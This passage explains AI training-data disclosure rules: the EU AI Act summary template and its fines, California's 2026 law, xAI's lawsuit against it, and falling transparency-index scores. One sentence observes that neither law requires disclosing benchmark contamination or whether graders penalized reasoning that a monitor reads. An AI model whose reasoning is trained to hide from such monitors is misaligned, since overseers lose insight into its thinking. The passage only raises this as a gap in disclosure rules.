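Under the EU template, developers are asked to name large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by amount of content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only categories of sites. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

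Enforcement may not involve checking the data. The AI Act's introductory text says that the EU's AI Office should monitor compliance "without verifying or proceeding to a work-by-work assessment of the training data" for copyright. The Act separately requires developers to document their training methods and the origin of their data, and to give the AI Office this documentation on request. Regulators can therefore learn much more than the public summary contains, but independent evaluators have no general right to see the documentation.

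California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released since 2022. Developers must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the datasets include copyrighted or personal material, and whether they used synthetic data. They can meet many of these requirements with general descriptions, and the law has no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

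Neither law requires a developer to publish whether its training data contained a particular benchmark, or whether its graders penalized the reasoning that a monitor reads. Voluntary disclosure is not making up for this. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the companies and questions changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.
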